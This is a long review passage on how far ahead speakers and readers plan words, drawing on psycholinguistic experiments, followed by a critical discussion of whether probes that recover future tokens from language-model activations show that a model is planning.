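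Brain recordings can show when an effect begins, but movements of the mouth and face disturb the signal, so only the period before speech is usable. In their first experiment, Zhao and Yang analysed the 600 ms after the pictures appeared, and they had to drop about 17% of trials because of errors, early speech or poor recordings. If speakers selected a word after that window but before speaking, the effect would appear only in the latencies. The latencies showed no effect for the second noun either, which supports the conclusion more strongly than the recordings alone, but the conclusion still conflicts with Meyer's.

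### Why a missing delay does not mean missing preparation

Griffin (2001) varied how hard each word was to choose. Some objects have one obvious name, while a schooner might be called a "ship", a "boat" or a "sailboat". Participants described three objects in sentences of the form "The A and the B are above the C". They started speaking later when A was hard to name, but the difficulty of naming B and C did not affect when they started.

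Griffin also tracked where participants looked. People tend to look at an object while they prepare its name, and the time participants spent looking at objects during speech reflected how hard it was to choose the names and retrieve their sounds. So participants prepared the later words after they had begun speaking, which onset latencies alone would not have shown.

A later word can even be fully prepared before speech begins without affecting onset latency, because latency reflects only the preparation that speakers wait for. Suppose a speaker needs 800 ms to prepare "dog" and works on "flower" at the same time. If "flower" takes 500 ms in an easy condition and 700 ms in a hard one, the speaker starts at 800 ms in both. A null result therefore means only that the later word's difficulty did not delay the start. The speaker may have prepared the word fully, partly, or not at all.

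A short first word can also delay the start of speech. Griffin later found that people asked to name two objects began sooner with "windmill, carrot" than with "wig, carrot", although the longer word should take more time to prepare. The usual explanation, given in *Lexical Planning in People Who Stutter* (Zhao and Lian, 2021), is that speakers have little time to prepare the second word while saying a short first one, so they prepare more of it before they start.

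Gaze can be recorded continuously, so researchers can also use it to look for signs that speakers are planning their message. Konopka recorded the eye movements of 51 English speakers as they described pictures, such as one of a tailor cutting a dress. The dress comes last in the sentence, and nothing about it affects the words "The tailor is cutting". In half of the pictures, a second dress lay nearby, so the speaker had to say which one the tailor was cutting, using either a short phrase ("the long dress") or a longer one ("the dress with sleeves").

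Speakers who needed to tell two dresses apart looked less at the tailor between 200 and 600 ms after the picture appeared, long before they spoke at around two seconds. But they did not seem to be working out the full description. When a short description was enough, they looked at the tailor less as the phrase for the dress got longer, but when they needed a long one, they looked at the tailor more, apparently putting off the hard part. Konopka infers that the early message included the dress and the need to distinguish it, but not the detail about sleeves. Speakers can thus anticipate what kind of ending is coming without having settled its wording.

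The pictures also differed in how much there was to look at. Sleeves drew attention early even when there was only one dress and no reason to mention them. More complex objects delayed speech by about 150 ms whether or not they needed a longer description, and Konopka attributes part of this delay to visual processing. A second dress added a similar delay of 156 ms, some of which could also be visual. Konopka argues that the effects were more than a brief distraction because they lasted beyond 600 ms and depended on the length of the phrases speakers then used.

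### Sums with and without a deadline

Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, asked people to add two numbers, which let them make the end of a sentence harder without changing a picture. An earlier study of mental arithmetic by Brysbaert and colleagues had suggested that speakers start an answer before they have all of it. In that study, French speakers, who say "twenty-five", were 56 ms faster to answer 21 + 4 than 4 + 21. Dutch speakers, who say "five and twenty", were 51 ms faster with the opposite order. Each group was faster when the problem began with the part of the answer they would say first.

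In Ferreira and Swets' first experiment, 96 people added pairs of two-digit numbers. The difficulty of the ones and tens columns varied separately. Both columns are easy in 21 + 22, the ones are harder in 21 + 26, and the tens are harder in 21 + 62. One group said only the sum, another said "43 is the answer", and a third said "The answer is 43". If speakers plan only their next word or two, the third group could say "The answer is" immediately and calculate while saying it.

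On problems that needed no carrying, the third group took 2,281 ms to start speaking, about the same as the group that said only the sum (2,299 ms) and the group that put the sum first (2,307 ms). Hard columns delayed all three groups equally. Ferreira and Swets had asked everyone to answer quickly but to be sure the answer was right, and participants seem to have finished the sum before speaking.

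The second experiment put 50 new participants under time pressure. A bar on the screen shrank over two to four seconds, and the computer beeped if they hadn't started speaking before it vanished. All of them answered with "The answer is" followed by the sum. The table compares the problems that appeared in both experiments. The extra time before speech in the first experiment is an average over all three groups.

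| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Time before speech | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
| Extra time before speech when the ones are hard | 274 ms | 26 ms |
| Extra time before speech when the tens are hard | 203 ms | No reliable difference |
| Extra time saying "The answer is" when the ones are hard | 13 ms (not significant) | 42 ms |
| Extra time saying "The answer is" when the tens are hard | 30 ms less | 30 ms |

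With the deadline, participants started more than 70% sooner and did much of the calculation while speaking. They took longer to say "The answer is" when the sum was hard, although the words were always the same. Researchers therefore measure durations as well as latencies. From latency alone, they would have concluded that the tens column did not slow participants under the deadline, when it actually slowed their speech.

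A hard ones column still delayed the first word by 26 ms, even though speakers said the ones digit last. They had therefore begun some work on the last word before they started speaking. They had probably not finished it, since the same difficulty also slowed the words that followed.

Ferreira and Swets conclude that planning scope is partly a strategy. Participants waited before speaking in the first experiment but calculated while talking in the second, so the speech system does not force people either to start as soon as the first word is ready or to finish planning first. The hurried speakers were also more efficient. Without the deadline, answers lasted 1,232 ms on average, and the total time including the delay before speech was about 3.5 seconds. With the deadline, answers lasted 1,771 ms, but the total fell to about 2.4 seconds, and speakers were still correct on 96% of these problems.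 People can evidently plan while talking but prefer not to, perhaps because it is tiring.

The effect may not be due to the deadline alone, because Ferreira and Swets changed other things at the same time. Half of the problems in the second experiment were easier ones with a single-digit number. The problem also stayed on the screen while participants spoke, whereas in the first experiment it vanished as soon as they made a sound, which gave them a good reason to solve it before speaking.

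An earlier Dutch study by Wheeldon and Lahiri found a similar pattern in a task without arithmetic. Participants answered questions with sentences such as "Ik zoek het water" ("I seek the water"). When they spoke as soon as they could, the time they took to start depended on the complexity of the first phonological word, which is a word plus any small unstressed words attached to it in speech. When they had time to prepare carefully, it depended on the whole sentence. Ferreira and Swets dispute that speakers in a hurry plan only that first unit. They suggest that a speaker may need at least the subject and the verb before starting a clause, and their own participants had begun planning more than that before they spoke.

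The arithmetic task mostly concerns planning the message, because a speaker has to work out the number before choosing the word for it, so it cannot settle the dispute between Meyer and Griffin over when speakers select words. But if people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the task, two experiments with different instructions, pictures and time pressure can find different planning scopes without either being wrong.

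Before their second experiment, Ferreira and Swets let four people word their answers however they liked, expecting that they might add filler such as "I think that" to gain time. All four said "The answer is" in every one of the 448 trials. They seem to have gained time only by saying those words more slowly.

### Familiar words, busy minds and individual speakers

Participants in these experiments often learn the names of the pictures beforehand, or use the same few words dozens of times. This reduces errors but may change what the experiment measures. Well-practised words take little effort, so speakers may prepare more of them in advance than they would in conversation, or may have so little left to prepare that no effect appears. Ots argues that message planning is most natural when the experiment's ideas and words are new to people, and so had participants describe new pictures in their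 own words. But their descriptions then vary, which makes onset latencies harder to compare.

*Linguistic experience and processing speed differentially affect lexical retrieval and structural assembly* (Hintz and Momenian, 2026) shows how much practice matters. Dutch participants took an average of 951 ms to start naming a single picture, but only 803 ms to start a phrase such as "twee blauwe honden" ("two blue dogs"). The phrases used a dozen short, common nouns that participants had already practised, while the single pictures had more varied names. Someone who compared the two averages without knowing this might conclude that people plan less for a phrase than for a word.

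Memory load, like time pressure, can reduce how far ahead speakers plan. In a typical experiment, participants hold a list of words or digits in mind while they describe a picture, and they often prepare less of the description before they start speaking. In the evidence that Ots reviews, load seems to affect the preparation of sounds more than the choice of words and grammar, and even for sounds the effect depends on what people have to remember.

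People also differ, and an average can hide two groups with different habits. But two speakers can differ in timing without differing in how far ahead they plan, because one may just find words more slowly. Zhao and Lian faced this problem when studying 12- and 13-year-olds who stutter. A child who says "I sssplit it" may have started before preparing enough of "split", or may have prepared as far ahead as other children but needed longer to find the word. Zhao and Lian reasoned that if these children had trouble finding words, pictures from a single category should be especially hard for them to name. Category had a smaller effect on the children who stuttered than on the others, both for single words and for pairs of nouns, and Zhao and Lian concluded that children who stutter plan less far ahead.

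Hintz and Momenian used both onset latency and duration to study differences among fluent adults. They gave 169 Dutch speakers tests of memory, reasoning, reaction speed and knowledge of language, then had them name pictures, produce phrases and describe scenes in full sentences. They expected that people with better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) might plan more before speaking, and so start later and then finish faster.

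The results roughly fit. People with better working memory spoke for about 15 to 19 ms less for each standard deviation increase in memory score. They also started slightly later, but only in one of the two main analyses, and only after Hintz and Momenian adjusted for the other abilities. Working memory on its own did not reliably correlate with how soon people started speaking, and Hintz and Momenian treat the finding about later starts with caution.

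The durations do not clearly support the planning account either. If better working memory shortens speech because people have prepared the later words, it should speed up sentences but make little difference to single words, which have no later words to prepare. Hintz and Momenian found no reliable difference between the three tasks in the effect of working memory. People with better working memory also said single words more quickly, so at least part of the effect probably does not come from planning ahead.

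## Do speakers settle on one wording or keep several available?

How far ahead a speaker plans is separate from how definite the plan is. Someone may know from the start that a sentence will mention toys and children without having decided which to mention first. "Sheila gave the toys to the children" and "Sheila gave the children the toys" mean nearly the same, and after "Sheila gave" both are still possible. Psycholinguists call this syntactic flexibility, meaning that the grammar offers more than one structure for the same message. It is the closest human counterpart to option-preserving hedging, but the match is imperfect because speakers in these experiments usually already have the words and only the order is open, whereas a poet starting a line may not yet have its last word.

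### "Give" and "donate"

Some verbs allow only one structure. For example, "Sheila donated the toys to the children" is grammatical, but "Sheila donated the children the toys" is not. *Is It Better to Give Than to Donate?* (Ferreira, 1996) used this difference between verbs to test two accounts of how speakers choose a structure.

In the competitive account, each possible structure becomes active and suppresses the others until one is chosen. "Give" activates two structures that suppress each other, so the choice should take longer than with "donate". A small computer simulation of this account was slowest when the verb was "give" and nothing else favoured either structure.

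In the incremental account, speakers build the sentence a phrase at a time, and the noun most active when they reach the place after the verb goes there, so the two word orders don't compete. If that noun is "toys", the speaker says "gave the toys to the children", and if it is "children", the speaker says "gave the children the toys". After "donated", only "toys" can come next, so a speaker who thinks of "children" first has to wait.

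An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose each noun takes either 300 or 500 ms to become ready, with equal probability and independently of the other. After "donated", the speaker has to wait for "toys", which takes 400 ms on average. After "gave", the speaker can go on with whichever noun is ready first. The wait is then 500 ms only when both nouns are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 350 ms.

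In Ferreira's first experiment, participants read "I gave" or "I donated", then saw two nouns in random order and made a sentence from them as quickly as they could. Because "give" and "donate" also differ in other ways, such as how common they are, half of the trials included the word "to", which participants had to use. With "to", even "gave" allowed only one word order, so participants had a choice in only one of the four conditions, "gave" without "to".

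Participants made the fewest errors and started speaking soonest in the flexible condition, though the difference in starting time was only marginally significant when Ferreira analysed it by participant. They used both orders, putting the toys first in 52% of flexible trials and the children first in 27%.

A second experiment used pronouns to remove the choice. Speakers can say either "I gave him the toy" or "I gave the toy to him", but "I gave the child it" is awkward at best, which leaves only "I gave it to the child". This time speakers were clearly faster in the flexible condition, but flexibility may not be the reason. They started sentences like "I gave him the toy" after 1,009 ms on average, but took 1,177 ms to start those like "I gave the toy to him", about the same as for "I gave it to the child". The advantage might therefore come from sentences like "I gave him the toy" being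 quick to start. Familiarity may also have helped, since "him" or "her" follows "gave" about 3.6 times as often as "it" does in ordinary usage. The first experiment is less open to the objection about sentence type, because even the slower kind of sentence started 30 ms sooner in its flexible condition than sentences did in any other condition.

Ferreira's third experiment used active and passive sentences, such as "The story confused John" and "John was confused by the story". Participants produced sentences more easily when they could choose between the two forms than when the grammar forced them to use the passive, but they did just as well when it forced them to use the active.

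These results count against the competitive model, in which a second active structure can only hinder the speaker. None of the three experiments found that it did. They limit how large any hindrance could be, but don't show that there is none. In the example with invented figures, flexibility saves 50 ms. If competition between the two structures added 30 ms, speakers would still start 20 ms sooner after "gave", and an experimenter would see only that gain.

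The experiments also don't show whether speakers try to keep their options open, because Ferreira supplied the verb. To find out, researchers would have to let people choose between "gave" and "donated" and see whether they preferred "gave" when they were unsure which noun would come to mind first.

### When alternatives slow speakers down

Other experiments have found that speakers take longer to begin when they have more alternatives. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* compares English with Russian, which allows more ways of arranging a sentence. Speakers of both languages first described pictured events in as many ways as they could, with 15 seconds for each picture, and the Russian speakers used more structures. New participants then described the same pictures in one sentence each. Almost all of them used the ordinary order of subject, verb and object, but the Russian speakers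 took longer to begin. More alternatives in the first experiment were associated with later starts in the second, even after the researchers allowed for the difference between the languages.

Structures that the speakers never used therefore seem to have slowed them down. But nobody varied flexibility while keeping the language and the picture the same, and an event that people can describe in many ways may also be harder to interpret.

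A Korean study that followed Ferreira's method more closely also found slower starts when speakers had a choice. The researchers suggested that grammar explains the difference from English. In a simple English sentence, the noun before the verb is the subject. In Korean, a marker attached to the noun shows its role, so the first noun can be either the subject or the object, and the speaker must decide which before saying the marker.

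Van de Velde (2015), in *Incrementality and flexibility in sentence production*, looked for competition within a single language. Many Dutch verbs allow both structures, but some strongly favour one. "Serveren" ("serve") has only a weak preference, while "voorschotelen" ("dish out") strongly favours naming the recipient first. Thirty-six participants read sentences with both kinds of verb and then reproduced them from memory. They took 851 ms to start when the verb had a weak preference and 814 ms when it had a strong one.

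Van de Velde attributes the 37 ms difference to competition between structures. If that is right, people who are bad at ignoring irrelevant information should have particular trouble with the flexible verbs. Participants therefore also took a test of this ability, reporting the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. Those who did badly tended to be slower on some of the flexible sentences, but the trend was only marginally significant.

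These findings may conflict with Ferreira's less than they appear to. Ferreira's participants could use whichever order came more easily, whereas Van de Velde's had to reproduce a sentence they had read and switched to the other structure on only 3% of trials. The Russian speakers also nearly always used the same order. Having alternatives may have hindered speakers in both studies because they rarely used them to make speaking easier. This would not explain the Korean result, though, which came from a task much like Ferreira's.

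In ordinary conversation, having a choice of wordings appears to disrupt speech little, if at all. In *Variation isn't that hard*, Gardner, Uffing and colleagues (2021) examined 7,161 turns from recorded telephone calls by 34 young American women. They found 6,268 places where the speaker could have used a different grammatical form, covering 20 kinds of choice, and measured how often the speakers said "um" or "uh" and how long they fell silent. Turns with more choices did not contain more "ums" and "uhs" or more silence. However, the study could easily miss a delay as short as van de Velde's, because it counted a gap as silence only if it lasted longer than 130 ms.

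### Does an open choice make speakers plan further ahead?

If either noun might follow the verb, a speaker may start preparing both. Van de Velde and Meyer tested this idea in *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope*, using Dutch verbs with weak and strong preferences for one order of the nouns.

Participants saw a sentence one word at a time, at 100 ms per word, and then did a short memory task with digits, which made the exact wording harder to remember. They were then shown the opening of the sentence, such as "De ober" ("The waiter"), and completed the sentence as fast as they could, starting with the verb. The method assumes that people remember the meaning and rebuild the sentence from it. Their mistakes fit this assumption, as they often replaced a word with one of similar meaning, such as "entrepreneur" for "buyer".

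In the main experiment, the last noun was either common or rare. For example, the waiter might serve the customer "de maaltijd" ("the meal") or "het feestmaal" ("the banquet"). People take longer to retrieve rare words, so "feestmaal" should delay the verb if speakers plan the noun before they say the verb.

Participants started speaking sooner when the last noun was common if the verb was flexible, but the noun's frequency made no reliable difference if the verb was strongly biased. This interaction between verb type and noun frequency was about 55 ms and only just significant, but it became stronger when van de Velde and Meyer used each noun's exact frequency instead of two categories. The effect also seemed to come mostly from people who were generally slow to start speaking, though the evidence for that was weaker still.

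An earlier experiment in the same study varied the first noun after the verb and found no effect on starting times. The last noun was always rare in that experiment, and van de Velde and Meyer suspected that speakers had waited for it before starting, whichever noun came first. Differences among those rare nouns gave this some support, but only for one of the two structures.

Flexibility thus seems to have made speakers plan further ahead, although one might expect speakers who leave a decision open to plan less far. Speakers may have prepared both nouns because either could have come next. Alternatively, the two structures may have competed, and speakers may have used the delay to retrieve the nouns. Van de Velde and Meyer could not tell which explanation was right. The thesis proposes tracking eye movements as well as starting times, to separate time spent on competition from time spent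 on planning.

The experiment also differs quite a bit from free composition. Van de Velde and Meyer had to discard about a third of the trials, mostly because participants got the sentence wrong. In the rest, participants changed the order of the nouns only eight times across the two experiments. They had recently read both nouns, so the verb left open at most where each one would go.

### A word that buys time

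English speakers can often choose whether to say "that", as in "The coach knew (that) you missed practice". Without it, a listener who has heard "The coach knew you" may think the coach was acquainted with you, and has to revise this interpretation at "missed". A considerate speaker who anticipated this misreading would include "that" to prevent it.

Ferreira and Dell (2000), in *Effect of ambiguity and lexical availability on syntactic and lexical production*, tested this explanation against a simpler one, in which speakers say words as they become available. In six experiments, speakers did not consistently use "that" to avoid the ambiguity. They tended to leave it out when the words that followed were easy to retrieve, either because those words repeated something from earlier in the sentence or because the experimenters had cued them. Ferreira and Dell concluded that speakers choose structures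 that let them mention available material early.

*'That' as syntactic pause*, a conference paper, reports that speakers said "that" more often when the subject of the second clause was hard to retrieve because it resembled other words in meaning. They also hesitated more in those sentences, and the use of "that" correlated with the rate of hesitation.

A word used in this way can look like foresight. Suppose a speaker says "that" whenever the next word is not ready, and a repeated word is ready 80% of the time but a new word only 30% of the time. "That" will then come before 20% of repeated words and 70% of new ones. If both kinds are equally common, a listener who predicts a new word after hearing "that" will be right 78% of the time. The speaker said "that" because the later word was not ready, but seems to have chosen it to suit the later word.

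Retrieval may not be the whole explanation. In *Complementizers and Epistemic Authority*, Tollan and Palaz list two others that researchers have proposed, avoiding ambiguity and information density. According to the information density explanation, speakers use optional words to spread information more evenly, so they add "that" when what follows is hard to predict. To do this, they would need some estimate of how surprising the next words will be. But unexpected words also tend to be harder to retrieve, so the retrieval and information density explanations often predict the same choice. The conference paper suggests another possibility, that speakers use "that" to warn listeners of a difficulty. They could do this when they notice that a word is slow to come, without knowing which word it will be.

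### What readers expect after "a" or "an"

Much of the research on whether people hold one word or several in mind studies readers rather than speakers or writers. A reader who expects "kite" after "The boy went outside to fly a" did not choose the "a". Evidence from readers can show how people represent words that have not yet appeared, but not that people choose their words to lead to a later one when they speak or write.

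DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005), in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, used the fact that "a" and "an" mean the same but come before different sounds. Participants read sentences about a boy who goes out on a breezy day to fly either "a kite" or "an airplane". Most people expect "a kite". If "an" produces a different brain response from "a" before the noun appears, the reader must have had some expectation about the sound of the next word.

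The researchers measured the N400, a negative change in voltage that peaks about 400 ms after a word and is larger when the word is less expected. To find out how expected each word was, they had other people complete the sentences and calculated the share who gave that word, known as its cloze probability. The N400 grew steadily smaller as cloze probability rose, both for the nouns and for the articles before them. The effect on the articles is more important because an effect on the noun alone could simply mean that "kite" is easier to fit into the sentence once it has appeared.

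In *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, Nieuwland and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 334 participants in nine laboratories. They found the effect on the nouns again but not the effect on the articles. Further analyses suggested that the articles might have some effect, but a far smaller one than the original study reported.

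The original group disputed this conclusion. In *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading*, Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020) combined their first data with data from two later experiments and found a small association between the article's probability and the voltage between 300 and 500 ms after it appeared. Both sides' estimates are thus compatible with a small effect, but the two sides disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to say that readers routinely anticipate the sound of a word.

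Even a clear null result for the articles would not show that readers had no particular noun in mind. "Kite" could still follow "an", as in "an old kite", so a reader who was sure about the kite might have little reason to react to the article.

### Several active words or one commitment

A smooth relationship between probability and the N400 suggests that readers activate several words, each to a different degree, but averaging across readers who each expect only one word can produce the same pattern. If 60% of people complete a sentence with "kite", every reader might activate "kite" moderately, or 60% of readers might expect only "kite" while the rest expect only something else. The average response could be the same in both cases. Cloze probability has the same problem. Each person usually gives just one answer, so it measures how much people differ, not how uncertain each person is.

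*Predictive Pre-updating and Working Memory Capacity* (Ness and Meltzer-Asscher, 2018) uses a distinction between pre-activation and pre-updating. In pre-activation, many words in long-term memory can become easier to use at once, to different degrees. In pre-updating, the reader adds one predicted word to the representation of the sentence in working memory before seeing it. In later work, Ness and Meltzer-Asscher propose that a reader moves from pre-activation to pre-updating when a word's activation passes a threshold. Graded activation and commitment would then be two stages of one process, so finding several active words early on would not rule out a commitment to one of them a moment later.

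A 2018 experiment looked for commitment to a noun before it appeared by measuring brain responses to the preceding verb. The verb produced a larger P600 when the context pointed strongly to one noun. The P600 is a positive change in voltage that begins around 600 ms after a word, and researchers often link it to the work of putting a sentence together. The difference was greater in people with better working memory. At the noun itself, the P600 was smaller when the context pointed strongly to one noun, and this reduction was also greater in people with better working memory, as if they had already done some of the work.

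How strongly readers expect "a" or "an" does not show whether they expect one noun strongly or many nouns weakly. Suppose one sentence leads readers to expect "kite" with 90% probability, while another leads them to expect nine nouns with 10% probability each, all beginning with a consonant. If the noun comes right after the article, "a" is 90% likely in both sentences. Other measures should differ between the two, as the table shows.

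| Measure | One noun at 90% | Nine nouns at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| N400 to the article | Smaller for "a" than for "an" | The same difference |
| N400 to the likeliest noun | Very small | Larger, because no single noun is very likely |
| P600 at the verb, before the noun | Larger if the reader commits to the noun | No increase from commitment |
| Response to an unexpected but sensible noun | A late positive voltage over the front of the head, which researchers link to the cost of a failed prediction | Little or no such cost |

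The N400 to the noun shows how strongly readers expected it, but comes too late to show whether they had committed to it. The P600 at the verb comes early enough, but verbs that narrow down the next noun may also differ from other verbs in meaning, which could explain the effect. Extra processing difficulty after a failed prediction is useful evidence of commitment, because a reader who has slightly activated nine words has little to undo when a tenth appears.

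## Does finding a future word in a model's activations show that the model is aiming for it?

Researchers who study human readers have to use small changes in voltage to infer which word a reader expects. In a language model, researchers can record every activation and train a probe to predict a later word from the activations. The probe's success doesn't by itself show that the model had already chosen the word.

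Finding a future word in a model's activations doesn't show that the model is aiming for it, because the probe may be inferring the word from other information in the activations. Suppose a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and researchers train a probe on its activations to predict the number five places later. When the latest number is 6, the activations must represent 6, because the model needs it to produce 8. The probe can learn that 6 goes with 16 and be right every time, even if the model doesn't represent 16 until just before writing it.

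Activations can predict what a model will write later even if the model isn't aiming for it. For example, if nearby numbers in a series tend to be similar, the current number alone will predict later ones to some extent. Researchers do sometimes treat successful prediction as evidence of aiming. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses activations to predict numbers that a model will write up to 58 places later, and takes success as a sign of forward planning.

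A network computes its activations from the text so far, so all the information they hold about the future comes from that text and the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the model could estimate what it will write by running it forward many times. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the later word in a form a simple classifier can use. The model may represent the word itself or only something correlated with it, and it might not use the information later.

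### Decoding the next few tokens

Much of this work goes back to *Future Lens*, by Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), which studied GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues "New York City". Pal and colleagues asked whether a single layer's activations at "in" contain "York" as well as "New".

"Future Lens" first trained linear probes to predict later tokens from a model's activations. It also copied those activations into the model while the model was reading an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether the model would go on to write "New York City". The most successful version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten artificial tokens trained to bring the information out, and it recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at the best layers. A baseline that used only how often one token follows another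 reached 20.1% for the token after next.

That baseline is important because "York" is easy to guess after "New". In the copying experiments, the model also received the original tokens in between, so its input already included "New" when it predicted "York". Accuracy was more than twice the baseline, so the copied activations must have added something, but perhaps only the general topic of the sentence.

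Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Even at these positions, accuracy for the token after next was 26% when the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% when it gave more than 90%. The method therefore worked best where the text left little choice. It also worked outside well-known names. Accuracy on names of several tokens was 44%, 42% and 37% for the first, second and third tokens after the next one, about the same as on other text or slightly lower. Pal and colleagues did not describe these results as planning.

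Their tests stopped at three tokens beyond the next. *Where's the Plan?* tested longer distances, using linear probes on ordinary text in three larger models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The probes learned from only 1,000 passages, so training on more passages might have extended their range somewhat. The study's probes for rhymes did much better at a similar distance, so the decline is not the same for all text.

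### Why the information is there early

A model about to write "New" has probably already represented New York, and that representation will also help it write "York". Wu and colleagues would call this a breadcrumb, because the representation helps with the present token, rather than pre-caching for a later one. A probe for "York" would succeed in either case, so they compared ordinary models with myopic ones.

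Wu and colleagues also used probes on the artificial task in which a model sometimes has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. In ordinary models, linear probes could recover each sine from the activations at the position where its number arrived. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because the task multiplies each number by ten before taking the sine, which leaves almost no correlation between the number and the result.

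In one version, the model had to give the sum at only 1% of positions. Each sine therefore had about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of not being needed at any of the next ten positions, but the model computed it anyway. This is clear evidence of preparation, but the model was not aiming for a particular output, because the sum would also include numbers that had not yet arrived.

Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained small models on multiplication problems, with the numbers padded with zeros to a fixed length. Predicting a padding zero takes almost no computation, so the network can start on the answer. Ordinary models did better when numbers of up to five digits were padded to ten digits instead of five, but myopic models did worse. On problems with two five-digit numbers, the myopic models' accuracy fell from 39% to 5%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of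 finding the relevant digits in a longer input.

On ordinary text, breadcrumbs seemed to explain most of the benefit. Using this text, Wu and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model that read its earlier activations from a frozen ordinary model, so that training optimized its own activations only for predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model, so preparing for later tokens had made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one.

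Wu and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with model size. However, they used Pythia models, which had already been through ordinary training, so some of the gap could come from larger models having more to unlearn.

The distinction between breadcrumbs and pre-caching concerns why a model computes something, not whether it is aiming at a word. A breadcrumb can affect a later word just as pre-cached information can. If a representation of "rabbit" helps a model choose "starving" and later makes it write "rabbit", it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, even though it was useful straight away. Their second condition requires an effect on the words in between, so a representation of "rabbit" that had no effect until the last word would be pre-caching without backward planning.

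### Predicting features of a whole response

Other researchers have tried to predict general features of a response before the model writes any of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks on the activations that models produced while reading a prompt. They predicted six features:

- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution
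- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether its view of a factual claim would be accurate

The probes worked on all six, in four models of seven or eight billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked, less accurately, on another set for the same task. Probes for length and the choice of animal did better on larger models within each family. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

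But a reader can often guess these features from the prompt. One prompt asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, and someone who had seen many of the model's answers could guess that the answer would be long. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a frog than a squirrel. For the last four features, Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing. That comparison shows that the activations contain relevant information, but a classifier given only the words of the prompt might do just as well.

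The models also always chose their most probable token, so the prompt determined every feature of the response, including any that the model settled only in the last sentence.

*LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions about length, trains probes at the first token of the response and suggests that a strong correlation with the final length means the model has "implicitly decided on the response length". But a model that wrote each sentence without aiming for any length would still produce longer answers to some questions than to others, and the probe could learn which questions those are.

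Dong and colleagues also asked models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that models hold more planning information than they can report. But the probes were trained on many recorded answers and their lengths, while the base models saw only a few examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none. The gap may be due more to that training than to a hidden plan.

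When Dong and colleagues applied the probes at points during the response, accuracy was high at first, lower in the middle and higher again near the end. They suggest that models form an overall plan, turn to local details and then return to the plan. However, the probes' training examples came from the end of the prompt and from points before the revealing word, often shortly before it, so the probes may work best in places like those. Lower accuracy in the middle also would not show that the model had abandoned a plan, because it can still use attention at later positions to retrieve what it stored at the prompt.

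Results also depend on how easy the outcome is to guess. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models for their final answers on 12 tasks while the models wrote out their reasoning. One task asked whether a digit appeared an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, such as common-sense questions, the probes could partly predict the answer from early activations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a rough impression from pattern matching rather than a precise plan. They would presumably say the same of Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice result, which also came from common-sense questions.

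Some researchers define planning as decodability. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning a paragraph if its activations reveal the paragraph's content before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a powerful probe might infer a plan that the model does not have, and that a probe's failure does not rule out a plan. They reconstructed a paragraph from activations at the break before it, then compared the result with what the model wrote when it saw only the paragraph's first few tokens, a more informative baseline than chance.

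The better of the two methods scored 0.55 on a measure of similarity to the real paragraph. The model scored 0.20 when shown none of the paragraph's tokens and 0.50 when shown the first five, so the activations at the break helped about as much as those five tokens. When the model had all the preceding text and wrote the paragraph afresh, it scored 0.82. On this measure, the activations gave a little over half of the improvement that the preceding text gave (0.35 out of 0.62). The rest was either available only from the earlier text or present at the break in a form that the method could not extract.

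### Testing the story animals

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Dong and colleagues' probes had found something the models use. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked models to continue each with one sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories, usually more than 600, in which the model chose one of its four most common animals. They then trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

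On Llama-3 8B, the one model that both studies used, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. F1 combines how often the probe is right when it predicts an animal with the share of that animal's stories it finds. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing among four animals scores at most about 0.25. On the Qwen3 models, the probe scored close to 0.6 for those with 8 and 32 billion parameters and below 0.5 for the others, including the 14-billion model, so scores did not rise steadily with size.

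The next experiment used activation patching. Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. At every layer, they replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second. If the first prompt had led to a fox and the second to a rabbit, the patch replaced everything at that position that could have represented the fox. A model that relied on that position for its choice of animal should now write about a rabbit.

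This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Some of those changes may not have come from a stored animal. The patch forces the model to begin with the first word of the other story's continuation, and a different first word could by itself lead to a different animal. Researchers could measure this effect by forcing the first word without patching.

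The continuations also gave little sign of preparing for a particular animal. In one story, Mia and Dad are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox" darts into the garage. The words before "fox" would suit a cat or a squirrel equally well, so the model could have written them without having chosen the animal. Hanna and Ameisen see this as a sign that the model did not need to plan backward. This is weaker evidence than the patching, because a model that had already chosen "fox" could have written the same words.

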